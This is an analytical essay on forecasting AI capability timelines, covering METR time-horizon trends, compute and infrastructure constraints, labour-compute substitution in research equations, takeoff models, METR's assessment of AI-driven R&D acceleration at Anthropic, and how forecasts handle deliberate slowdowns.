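To turn the rule into dates, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, using tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For later years they used the company's projections to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that growth would continue after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate, and that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep increasing at its historical rate. In the resulting projection, compute grows about as fast as before until 2028 and then slows.

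AI would complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029, as it would if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, it would reach one-month tasks seven years later than on the old trend. One-week tasks at 50% reliability would be delayed by two years, or by seven if the relationship bends downwards, as it does in the better-fitting curve.

The delay depends on how many doublings remain before the milestone when the slowdown begins. If *n* doublings remain and the doubling time rises from *d* to *d*′, the milestone comes *n* × (*d*′ − *d*) later. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so it needs more doublings to reach the same milestone and is delayed longer.

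Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative, and it does hold a good deal fixed itself. It follows one company, chosen because OpenAI had the most data, and the projections are a year old. If a competitor kept buying chips after OpenAI slowed down, the frontier would follow the competitor. (They also published a web app that converts any compute path into a horizon forecast, so readers can replace OpenAI's plans with their own guess.)

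They explicitly state a more important condition, that no software intelligence explosion occurs. In their main model, experiment compute is the only input to research, so adding human or AI researchers can't speed up research. If AI labour starts to make up for scarce compute, the model no longer applies from that date.

### The doubling time has halved

The trend has since become much steeper. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), reported that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours. That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at a seven-month doubling time.

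Some of the difference could come from the tasks. METR (2026) cautioned in January that it could not directly compare growth rates between its old and new task sets over the whole period, because it had not re-tested most of the older models. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the human completion times in the newest set are mostly estimates. The growth rate still seems fairly secure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, or a little over four months of progress at the current rate.

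Forecasters had begun to adjust well before November. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cut its estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Together with other changes, this moved Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The compute-only rule has trouble explaining the acceleration. With the constants given above, a seven-month doubling time requires research compute to grow about 3.8-fold a year, and a 3.6-month doubling time requires nearly 14-fold. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that compute growth has not accelerated and that only labour has, meaning the research that AI systems now do. Davidson also thinks AI became somewhat easier to improve, for example through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI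 research right now*, discusses a METR investigation that found Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in a year and that AI automation is probably the main reason it is still so fast.

The ratio of horizon growth to compute growth was steady for six years and then changed. Forecasters who extended the seven-month doubling trend wrongly assumed the ratio would stay fixed, which in this case made their predicted dates too late.

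Compute still matters, but how much a shortage would slow progress now depends on what caused the acceleration. If it came entirely from additional AI labour, then under Whitfill and colleagues' version of the equation with labour in it, compute accounts for a smaller share of total growth, and halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by about 23%. If the original rule still holds at the new, higher ratio, halving compute growth would slow it by 50%.

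The table applies both possibilities to two starting points, with a target of one working month (167 hours) in each case. The first starting point is METR's 27 hours. The second comes from the investor and author Ramez Naam, whose analysis Faisal reports. Using internal data that OpenAI published, Naam put the company's horizon on real-world tasks at an adjusted 16 minutes, at 80% reliability.

| Compute growth from November 2026 | Doubling time | Time from 27 hours (50% reliability) | Time from 16 minutes (80% reliability) |
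|---|---|---|---|
| Continues as before | 3.6 months | 9 months | 33 months |
| Halves, and AI labour caused the acceleration | 4.7 months | 12 months | 43 months |
| Halves, and the compute-only rule holds | 7.2 months | 19 months | 67 months |

If we start from METR's figure, AI reaches one-month tasks by mid-2028 even in the worst case, well before the 2033 in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast. A shortage can't delay the milestone much when it is fewer than three doublings away. If we start from Naam's figure, the same shortage could delay it by almost three years. The last column is probably optimistic as well, since it assumes that real-world tasks have the same doubling time as METR's, and Naam finds that the gap between the two has been widening. Two people who agree completely about the supply of chips can therefore disagree about how much it matters, because they disagree about how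 close AI already is to the milestone.

### How long it takes to build more

Whether compute growth will in fact slow depends partly on construction. Epoch AI estimated lead times in 2025, counting from the planning of a project to the deployment of the model. (A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI computation, and a fab is a factory that makes chips.)

| What has to happen | Investment in compute | Lead time |
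|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a fab substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Together, these figures imply about a year of additional lead time for every tenfold increase in a company's compute. The delays accumulate because investors prefer to see what one round earns before paying for the next. OpenAI probably had a little over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. After adjusting for lead times, Epoch AI puts it around 2035.

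A rough reconstruction shows where the five years come from. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 5.3 rounds of 2.2-fold growth. Each round is about a third of an order of magnitude, so if a tenfold increase adds a year, each round takes about four months longer than the one before. If the first round takes a year, all 5.3 take 9.3 years. This result is fairly sensitive to the added time per tenfold increase, which Epoch AI doesn't state consistently. Later in the same article, Epoch AI puts it at eight months, with four months as a plausible alternative. Those values give totals of 8.0 and 6.6 years.

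Spreading the same growth over 9.3 years instead of 5.3 would slow growth in the dollar value of the stock from 2.2-fold to about 1.6-fold a year. Because chips also get cheaper, by 0.12 orders of magnitude a year at Cotra's rate, total computation would grow roughly a third more slowly. Under the compute-only rule, a seven-month doubling time would become ten months, and a 3.6-month one would become a little over five. This slowdown is substantial but milder than the one in OpenAI's projections.

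Companies can postpone the effect by giving training a larger share of their compute, which leaves less for experiments. Epoch AI's estimate covers a company's total compute, and in 2025 Epoch expected that this shift could let developers keep increasing training runs fivefold a year for another year or two. If training goes from a tenth of research compute to half, training compute rises fivefold and experiment compute falls by 44%. With λ/β at 0.95, effective compute is then about 2.9 times higher than it would have been, which lengthens the horizon 1.6-fold. A developer can only do this once, and it adds less than one doubling of the horizon. It would also make the trend look unchanged for some time after growth in total compute had slowed.

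Lead times can be shortened. xAI built Colossus, a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government that treated AI as a second Manhattan Project could pay for a lot of construction in parallel. Epoch AI still expects a slowdown, and that seems right for the largest projects, where a company can't skip the queue by working harder.

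Forecasters can also go wrong by leaving out lead times. GATE, Epoch AI's model of the whole economy, has no explicit lead times, and the best policy in the model is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately. Epoch AI calls this prediction dubious.

### Chips, memory and power

Chip production falls furthest short of what the trend will eventually require. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, produced the equivalent of one to two million of Nvidia's H100 GPUs in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that a $300 billion investment could require tens or hundreds of millions of GPUs, and several companies would be competing for them. TSMC can expand its existing factories with new equipment, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, but delivery takes 12 to 18 months. Further expansion requires new factories. The one in Arizona was expected to take about three years to build, not counting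 permits and preparation.

Memory is a separate limit that Epoch AI's table doesn't list. An AI processor is of little use without high-bandwidth memory, and almost all of that comes from three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Making more processors therefore doesn't increase AI compute unless those companies expand production at the same time. A forecast with a single growth rate for "chips" assumes that memory production will keep up with processor production.

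Power becomes a constraint at around the scale companies have now reached. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts in 2025. A site ten times larger would need more than a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Crusoe, a data centre developer, planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts at Abilene, Texas, two years after starting construction. Meta expected its 1.5-gigawatt Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, a lead time of four to five years. The largest American power plants have taken two to six years to build. Federal environmental reviews took another 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, although Epoch AI expects reviews to be less of an obstacle now.

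The scarce input differs by country. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), which compares countries at each layer of the industry, ranks China ahead in energy and dominant in critical raw materials. It ranks a group of countries built around the G7 as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. American companies are more likely to be short of power, and Chinese companies short of chips. A model that uses a single worldwide growth rate for compute leaves out this difference.

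### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. As long as chip factories sell everything they can make, these controls mainly change who gets the chips and leave the total about the same. They should therefore considerably delay when a Chinese company reaches a given milestone, but have little effect on when the first company anywhere does.

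Under the compute-only rule, if the leader's horizon doubles every 3.6 months and a restricted competitor's compute grows half as fast, the competitor's horizon doubles every 7.2 months. After two years, the leader's horizon has pulled ahead by a further factor of ten. In practice the gap would probably be smaller, because a follower can train on a leader's outputs, which the rule doesn't account for.

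China's position in raw materials means it could also impose export restrictions of its own. If it cut off materials that chipmakers can't quickly replace, total chip production would fall, and the first system anywhere would arrive later. Timelines that mention export controls at all tend to treat them as a problem only for China, which leaves this possibility out.

### Money, and the autumn of 2026

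All of this construction needs investors who expect a return, and Epoch AI's argument about lead times depends on how those investors behave. They could in principle pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, but nobody knows what it would earn, and it would cost a noticeable fraction of world output. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. So companies expand in steps, and they can stop after any step if the returns disappoint.

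Shares tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Even a much worse fall would take time to affect the capability trend, because companies keep the chips they already own and will probably finish most of the buildings that are well under way. A company that cancels a very large data centre in November 2026 loses computing power it would have had in 2028 or 2029. The market therefore matters very little to a forecast for 2027 but quite a lot to one for 2032. Because of this lag, a steady time-horizon trend over the next year would be weak evidence that financing is still sound.

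The politics of construction changed at about the same time. In *The AI Backlash Will Hurt the People Politicians Want to Help*, an opinion piece for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Jamison and Haak (2026) describe data centres as a political liability for both parties in the 2026 campaigns. Candidates who had praised data centres for their jobs and tax revenue began to restrict them, citing electricity bills, environmental damage and the growing influence of AI. Jamison and Haak think this is a mistake. A restriction in one state mostly moves a project to another state and delays it by months. Restrictions in many states at once would lengthen the lead times in Epoch AI's table, at the scale where power and land are already the slowest part.

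Forecasters moved their dates earlier that autumn. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that they all now expected Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance before 2029. They changed their forecasts because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. In a post two days later, Davidson moved in the same direction because of the same report. Davidson considers that a lack of compute for experiments might slow research later, but does not mention share prices or the politics of data centres.

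The lag is one defence of this. Another is that Lifland and his colleagues had not assumed constant growth. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) wrote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that they expected growth in training compute and human labour to slow, and progress to slow with it, before counting any help from automated research. The AI Futures Project has also said that growth in both inputs slows over time in its model. A fall in technology shares is therefore some evidence for a slowdown that was already in the forecast.

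The new forecast's exclusions are less clear. Lifland and colleagues make it conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A collapse in financing is not deliberate, so the forecast has to allow for one. If investors left and the date slipped to 2030, the forecast would have been wrong. Restrictions on data centres are harder to classify. Politicians choose them, but many do so to keep electricity bills down, and any delay to AI is a side effect. If enough states passed such laws to delay the milestone, critics could call the forecast wrong, and Lifland and colleagues could reply that its condition had not been met.

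## Feedback from AI to AI research

When AI does part of the research, *g*, the yearly growth in effective compute, depends on how capable AI already is. Takeoff models describe this as a loop. AI takes over some of the tasks in AI research, the additional research makes software more efficient, and more efficient software produces AI that can take over more tasks. Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends mainly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and on whether extra researchers help without extra computers for their experiments.

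Davidson's Full Takeoff Model gives an idea of how much the loop matters. A simple calculation in the Open Philanthropy report estimates that human investment alone would close Davidson's 10,000-fold gap in effective compute in about eight years. A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks puts the time at about 12 years. When AI also automates research and other work as it improves, the time falls to about five years. Davidson then ran the model many times, varying the uncertain inputs, and got a median of about three years. The gap closed in less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and took more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

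Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* notes that if the training requirement for AGI is held fixed, a faster takeoff means AGI arrives later, because weaker systems do less to speed up research beforehand. If the date of the first useful systems is held fixed instead, a faster takeoff means AGI arrives sooner. The phrase "all else equal, a faster takeoff" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies what is held fixed.

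### The research equation

Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithmic progress had a single input, the computation that developers spend on experiments. To represent AI researchers, a model also needs labour. A standard way to add it is

*r*(*A*) ∝ *Q*^λ / *A*^β, where *Q* = [*a* × *L*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *E*^ρ]^(1/ρ).

As before, *A* is the efficiency of algorithms, *r*(*A*) is its growth rate and *E* is experiment compute. *Q* is total research effort, *L* is research labour from people and AI together, and *a* is the weight of labour, between 0 and 1. λ sets how much additional effort speeds up research, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. β sets the diminishing returns, and the higher it is, the more each improvement slows the next.

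The last parameter, ρ, sets how far labour can replace compute. Economists usually convert it to the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). At σ = 0, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses. At a very high σ, either can replace the other.

The table shows what happens to research effort when labour grows and experiment compute doesn't. Labour and compute start equal, with equal weights.

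| Research labour | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.3× | 1.4× | 1.5× |
| 10× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 4.3× |
| 100× | 2.0× | 10× | 30× |
| 1,000× | 2.0× | 32× | 266× |

σ hardly matters when labour doubles, but it matters more than anything else in the model when labour grows a thousandfold. At σ = 0.5, research effort can never more than double, however many AI researchers a company runs. In Davidson's model, unlimited cognitive labour would similarly raise the whole economy's output only about fourfold if technology and physical capital stayed fixed.

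### When progress accelerates by itself

Suppose AI does all the research, and the number of AI researchers a company can run rises in proportion to *A*. If compute for experiments doesn't matter, then *Q* also rises in proportion to *A*, and

*r*(*A*) ∝ *A*^(λ − β).

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, or λ/β > 1. If experiments do matter, a 1% rise in labour raises research effort by only *s*%, where *s* is between 0 and 1, and the condition becomes

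*s* × λ/β > 1.

At σ = 1, *s* equals the weight *a*, so with equal weights λ/β has to be above 2. If σ is below 1, *s* shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and any acceleration eventually stops unless the company gets more chips. If σ is above 1, *s* rises towards 1 and compute matters less and less.

The λ/β of 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues used would fail this test at any σ. But the test only accounts for additional copies, and better software also makes each copy a better researcher. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a version of the condition that includes both effects. If a 1% gain in efficiency raises AI capability by *u*%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by *v*%, progress accelerates by itself when *u* × *v* > β.

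They also roughly estimated whether this is happening. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. By their calculation, each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, the gain per point appeared to be about 9% since the launch of coding agents, so the loop seemed too weak in September 2026. They added that the gain had been rising and might soon cross the threshold.

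This condition has a built-in "all else equal" clause. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as what AI could achieve with no growth in human labour or compute. In practice both keep growing, so progress can speed up even when the condition isn't met. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold using a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections. When this number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. AI could pass that threshold before anyone sees an acceleration, and fast progress could have other causes, so the observed speed of progress doesn't show whether AI has passed it.

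### What each model freezes

The main takeoff models make different choices about what to leave out of the loop.

| Model | Compute during takeoff | Frozen or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Grows through spending and better chips, with AI doing part of the chip research | Training data, delays in putting AI to use |
| GATE | Grows through investment | How far AI can replace human labour, the list of tasks, construction lead times |
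| Davidson and Houlden | Fixed | Any growth in the supply of chips |
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast | Fixed | Any growth in the supply of chips |
| AI Futures Model | Follows a preset path | Automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy |

Davidson and Houlden deliberately hold compute fixed because they wanted to know how fast and how far a software intelligence explosion could go, and such an explosion by definition involves no additional hardware. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson and Houlden mainly use trends in how efficiently AI can match earlier performance, and express the gains as additional parallel workers. The AI Futures Project thinks research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, is more natural to measure.

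The AI 2027 takeoff forecast, which the same group published in April 2025 alongside its AI 2027 scenario, made the same assumption when estimating actual dates. It estimated how long human researchers alone would take to get from one milestone to the next, then shortened that time according to how much AI would speed them up. Each doubling of the speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the AI Futures Model's median case, where only research taste improves, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before.

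If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take about ten months at a ratio of 0.7 but six and a half years at 1.2. The AI Futures Project is very unsure of the ratio. In 38% of its simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the old forecast.

When compute is held fixed, a takeoff tends to either be explosive or stall. The AI Futures Model lets compute grow, so a feedback loop that would otherwise stall can still reach superintelligence a few years later. As a result, it gives less probability than the old forecast to both very fast and very slow takeoffs.

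It still leaves out AI that designs and builds chips. This is a large part of why Lifland raised the chance of a takeoff within three years by 17 percentage points, as described earlier, but the chance of one within a year only from 26% to 30%. New factories take time to build even with excellent AI, so ignoring hardware distorts a forecast of the third year much more than a forecast of the first.

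The Full Takeoff Model includes hardware but ignores the delay between developing an AI and using it. An unnamed reviewer pointed out in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that explosive growth requires this delay to shrink towards zero. Davidson had argued that a smaller gap in effective compute could represent practical difficulties in automating jobs. The reviewer replied that this might give the right length of takeoff but the wrong shape. Davidson used his judgement to allow for delays and sudden breakthroughs in his final estimates. These keep the median at three years but extend the slow end, giving a 10% chance that takeoff lasts more than 20 years.

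The reviewer also noticed the problem that Gundlach and colleagues measured years later. The Full Takeoff Model assumes that an algorithmic improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Using published results on the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the reviewer calculated that moving from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP would add a 150-fold saving that the model leaves out. Three more inventions like that would together cut compute by a factor of several million. This would make the takeoff faster than in Davidson's simulations, while delays would make it slower.

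GATE and the Full Takeoff Model both simulate what happens after AI has fully automated AI research, but neither team says its model does this well.

### Whether labour can replace compute

Whether a software intelligence explosion is possible depends largely on σ, because such an explosion adds labour without adding chips. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from 2014–2024 data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They fitted two versions of the equation and got opposite answers.

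The baseline version uses a company's total research compute, and finds that labour and compute are substitutes (σ above 1). The other version accounts for the growing size of frontier models. If a useful experiment has to be close to the size of the best current model, the same stock of chips can run fewer experiments each year. In this version, labour and compute are complements (σ below 1), and a large population of AI researchers would spend most of its time waiting for chips.

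Which reading is right depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues' work gives some support to the pessimistic reading. The Transformer's advantage over the older design was modest in small models and very large in big ones, so researchers who could run only small experiments might have undervalued it. The AI Futures Project, however, expects companies with plenty of AI labour to switch to research that needs fewer experiments. We can't tell from the historical data how well that would work, because compute grew much faster than staff over those years, whereas in a software intelligence explosion labour would grow much faster than compute.

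Neither reading seems strong enough to support a forecast. The choice of a single value for σ is perhaps the most important one in the model, and readers who see only the resulting date won't know that.

### An assumption nobody had noticed

The AI 2027 timelines model, a companion to the takeoff forecast, contained the clearest known case of an assumption that its authors had missed. The model extended the trend in time horizons and let AI speed up software research. It also implied that improving software never gets harder, so if AI made research twice as productive, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. "We didn't realize this implicit assumption and have now fixed it," the AI Futures Project wrote in December 2025.

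In terms of the research equation, the model had set β to zero and λ to 1. A lot of evidence counts against a β of zero. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where keeping progress steady has taken more and more research effort. Leaving out diminishing returns is especially odd because the companion takeoff forecast had a parameter for them.

With diminishing returns, a permanent doubling of research effort raises the growth rate only temporarily. Efficiency ends up 2^(λ/β) times as high as it would have been, then grows at its old rate. If λ/β is 0.95, that factor is 1.9, or about seven months of progress if efficiency triples each year. In the AI 2027 model, the same doubling would have added five years of progress over a five-year period. The help from AI has to keep increasing for progress to stay fast.

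The AI Futures Project fixed this and several other things in its new model. Its main milestone for the comparison is Superhuman Coder, an AI as productive as a company with 30 times as many programmers, all as good as its best one and working 30 times faster. With median parameters, the forecast date for this milestone moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
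| New parameter values, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Weaker effect of automation before Superhuman Coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and human labour | 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as an input to research | 1 year |

The unnoticed assumption accounts for only part of the two years in the second row. The old model also overestimated the contribution of partly capable AI, and a programming bug caused about half of that overestimate. The AI Futures Project doesn't say how much of the two years each cause explains. The comparison uses the version of the old model in which time horizons grow faster than exponentially. In the version with exponential growth, the old date was September 2028, and the shift is a little over three years.

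Even so, only about one year of the five came from new parameter values. Most of the rest came from correcting what the old model had left out or had allowed to grow too fast for too long. Varying the old model's parameters would never have revealed this, because it had no parameter for diminishing returns. The AI Futures Project says these improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did.

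### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For years, estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research relied on surveys and public benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

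The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

The interval covers statistical error but not the choice of method. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Another is that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors', which would make the pooled figure misleading.

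Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR guessed AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other causes probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short notes, suggests that causes other than AI agents doing research might explain all of the speedup in Anthropic's models. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody attributed that to AI agents. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, and the company may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

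This is a good explanation of how the acceleration began, and METR partly agrees with it. OpenAI's progress was roughly linear after its jump, so if nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's scores should keep rising linearly at the new, steeper rate. If AI is increasingly doing the research, they should accelerate again. Data from 2027 should help distinguish the two explanations, though Anthropic's best models may not be public by then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump.

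Outsiders can't check METR's attribution to AI. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other developers. According to Mowshowitz, the removed material includes the analysis of bottlenecks. METR did publish its conclusion that it saw no bottleneck or steep diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Bottlenecks and diminishing returns are what σ and β describe, so the best evidence on the two parameters that matter most to takeoff models is confidential.

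The assessment also mostly covers tasks with clear answers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow capabilities from the broad ones that matter to the economy, and warn that a feedback loop could accelerate the narrow ones much more. A forecast that applies METR's figure to all white-collar work assumes that the relationship between narrow and broad capabilities stays fixed.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

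### What a doubling implies about researchers

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra estimates how much by working backwards from the doubling. Progress comes from both better algorithms and training compute, so if compute doesn't grow any faster, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

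Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important, which is the σ = 1 column of the earlier table. Research effort is then the square root of the product of labour and compute, so a two- to threefold increase in effort takes a four- to ninefold increase in labour alone. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because ideas have also been getting harder to find during the months of faster progress. Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12-fold.

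The close match depends on the choice of σ, so it is less impressive than it looks. If labour and compute have equal weights and ideas don't get harder to find, raising research effort 2.5-fold takes 6.3 times the labour at σ = 1 and 4.7 times at σ = 2. At σ = 0.5 no amount of labour is enough, because effort can't more than double. If METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, this counts against the view that labour and compute are strong complements, at least so far. The argument is weaker if labour started with more than half the weight, because the ceiling on effort would then be higher.

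Thomas Kwa of METR also argues that researchers at Anthropic could be working more than twice as fast while research as a whole speeds up by less, because research needs compute as well as labour. The other tasks in a researcher's job can limit the speedup too. If a researcher spends half their time on work other than coding, and every project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, making coding instant would only double their output.

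### How the forecasts changed

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened only slightly and that it was somewhat more confident in them. Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's assessment, published less than three months later, implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, about 80% of the way from 1 to 1.9. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were their most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. The acceleration was also five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, which many readers had considered far too fast.

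Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who follows the question closely, had also expected only a small speed-up in 2026, of 1.15- to 1.3-fold.

Lifland and his colleagues now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They used several methods, which hold different things fixed.

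| Method | What it holds fixed | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | The recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | The recent trend, with no further speed-up from automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI helps them | The growth rate of that help | Mid-2028 |
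| Extend the rise in research productivity per ECI point | How fast that return increases | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | The model's structure and parameter ranges | February 2027 |

The first three methods leave out any further acceleration from automation and still give dates in 2027 or 2028. The forecast therefore doesn't depend on the feedback loop getting any stronger, which makes it harder to dismiss. But most of the five methods rely on data from a single company, so they are less independent than they appear. If Anthropic's acceleration was partly a delayed benefit from reinforcement learning, several of the dates would move later together.

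The last row gives the earliest date and is the hardest to trust. Filtering a model's runs is a reasonable way to update it if the model is basically sound and its parameters are a little off. Here the filter removes more than 96% of the runs, even from the most aggressive version, so the forecast rests on the few extreme runs that remain. A result that surprising may mean the equations are wrong, in which case the surviving runs match the data by luck. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates moved later, because most runs that reached 1.7 by November had been accelerating more steeply than that.

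Fixing a hidden assumption may not improve a forecast. The AI Futures Project was right to add diminishing returns, which helped to move its forecast for Superhuman Coder from January 2027 to December 2031. Less than a year later, the January 2027 date looks closer to what the group now expects. The old model overestimated how long a given speed-up would last, but the group had also underestimated the speed-up itself, so the two errors partly cancelled out.

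## Regulation and deliberate slowdowns

When Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027, they assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project was unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for one. Its supplementary documents implied that the forecasts included some adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention. In practice, the forecasters hadn't thought much about it, and some explicitly assumed the opposite. In August the group decided to make its future forecasts conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible", and edited the documents to match.

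The group described these forecasts as all-things-considered, so readers had good reason to take them as predictions about the actual world, including its politics. The group's published charts of how its forecasts have changed since 2021 may also mix forecasts that account for politics with forecasts that don't. If a forecaster used to push dates later to account for politics and stopped in August, the dates would move earlier without any news about AI.

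The August condition also differs slightly from the November condition, under which the forecast is exposed to a collapse in financing. Taken literally, August's "as fast as is technically feasible" rules out such a collapse, because money is not a technical limit. But the group's example in August was government intervention, so it probably meant much the same thing both times.

### Other ways to handle the problem

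Cotra asked only about when enough computation would be attainable, and did not try to model "the possibility of exogenous events halting the normal progress of AI research". Such events include wars and depressions as well as laws.

The best-known surveys of AI researchers contain a similar clause. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 and asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Grace and colleagues repeat the condition in their abstract, but Sarma and colleagues report the 2047 figure without it.

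It isn't obvious what the clause excludes. A world war would count as a major disruption to science, but a treaty that capped the size of AI training runs would leave nearly all other science alone, so respondents might disagree about whether it counts. Grace and colleagues also told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, which excludes laws against using such machines but not laws against developing them.

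A second question in the same survey gives a rough idea of how much the clause could matter. Grace and colleagues asked 774 respondents, without the clause, when every occupation would be fully automatable. This is nearly the same event, but the combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. Grace and colleagues say respondents who expected disruption could conceivably account for the 69-year gap.

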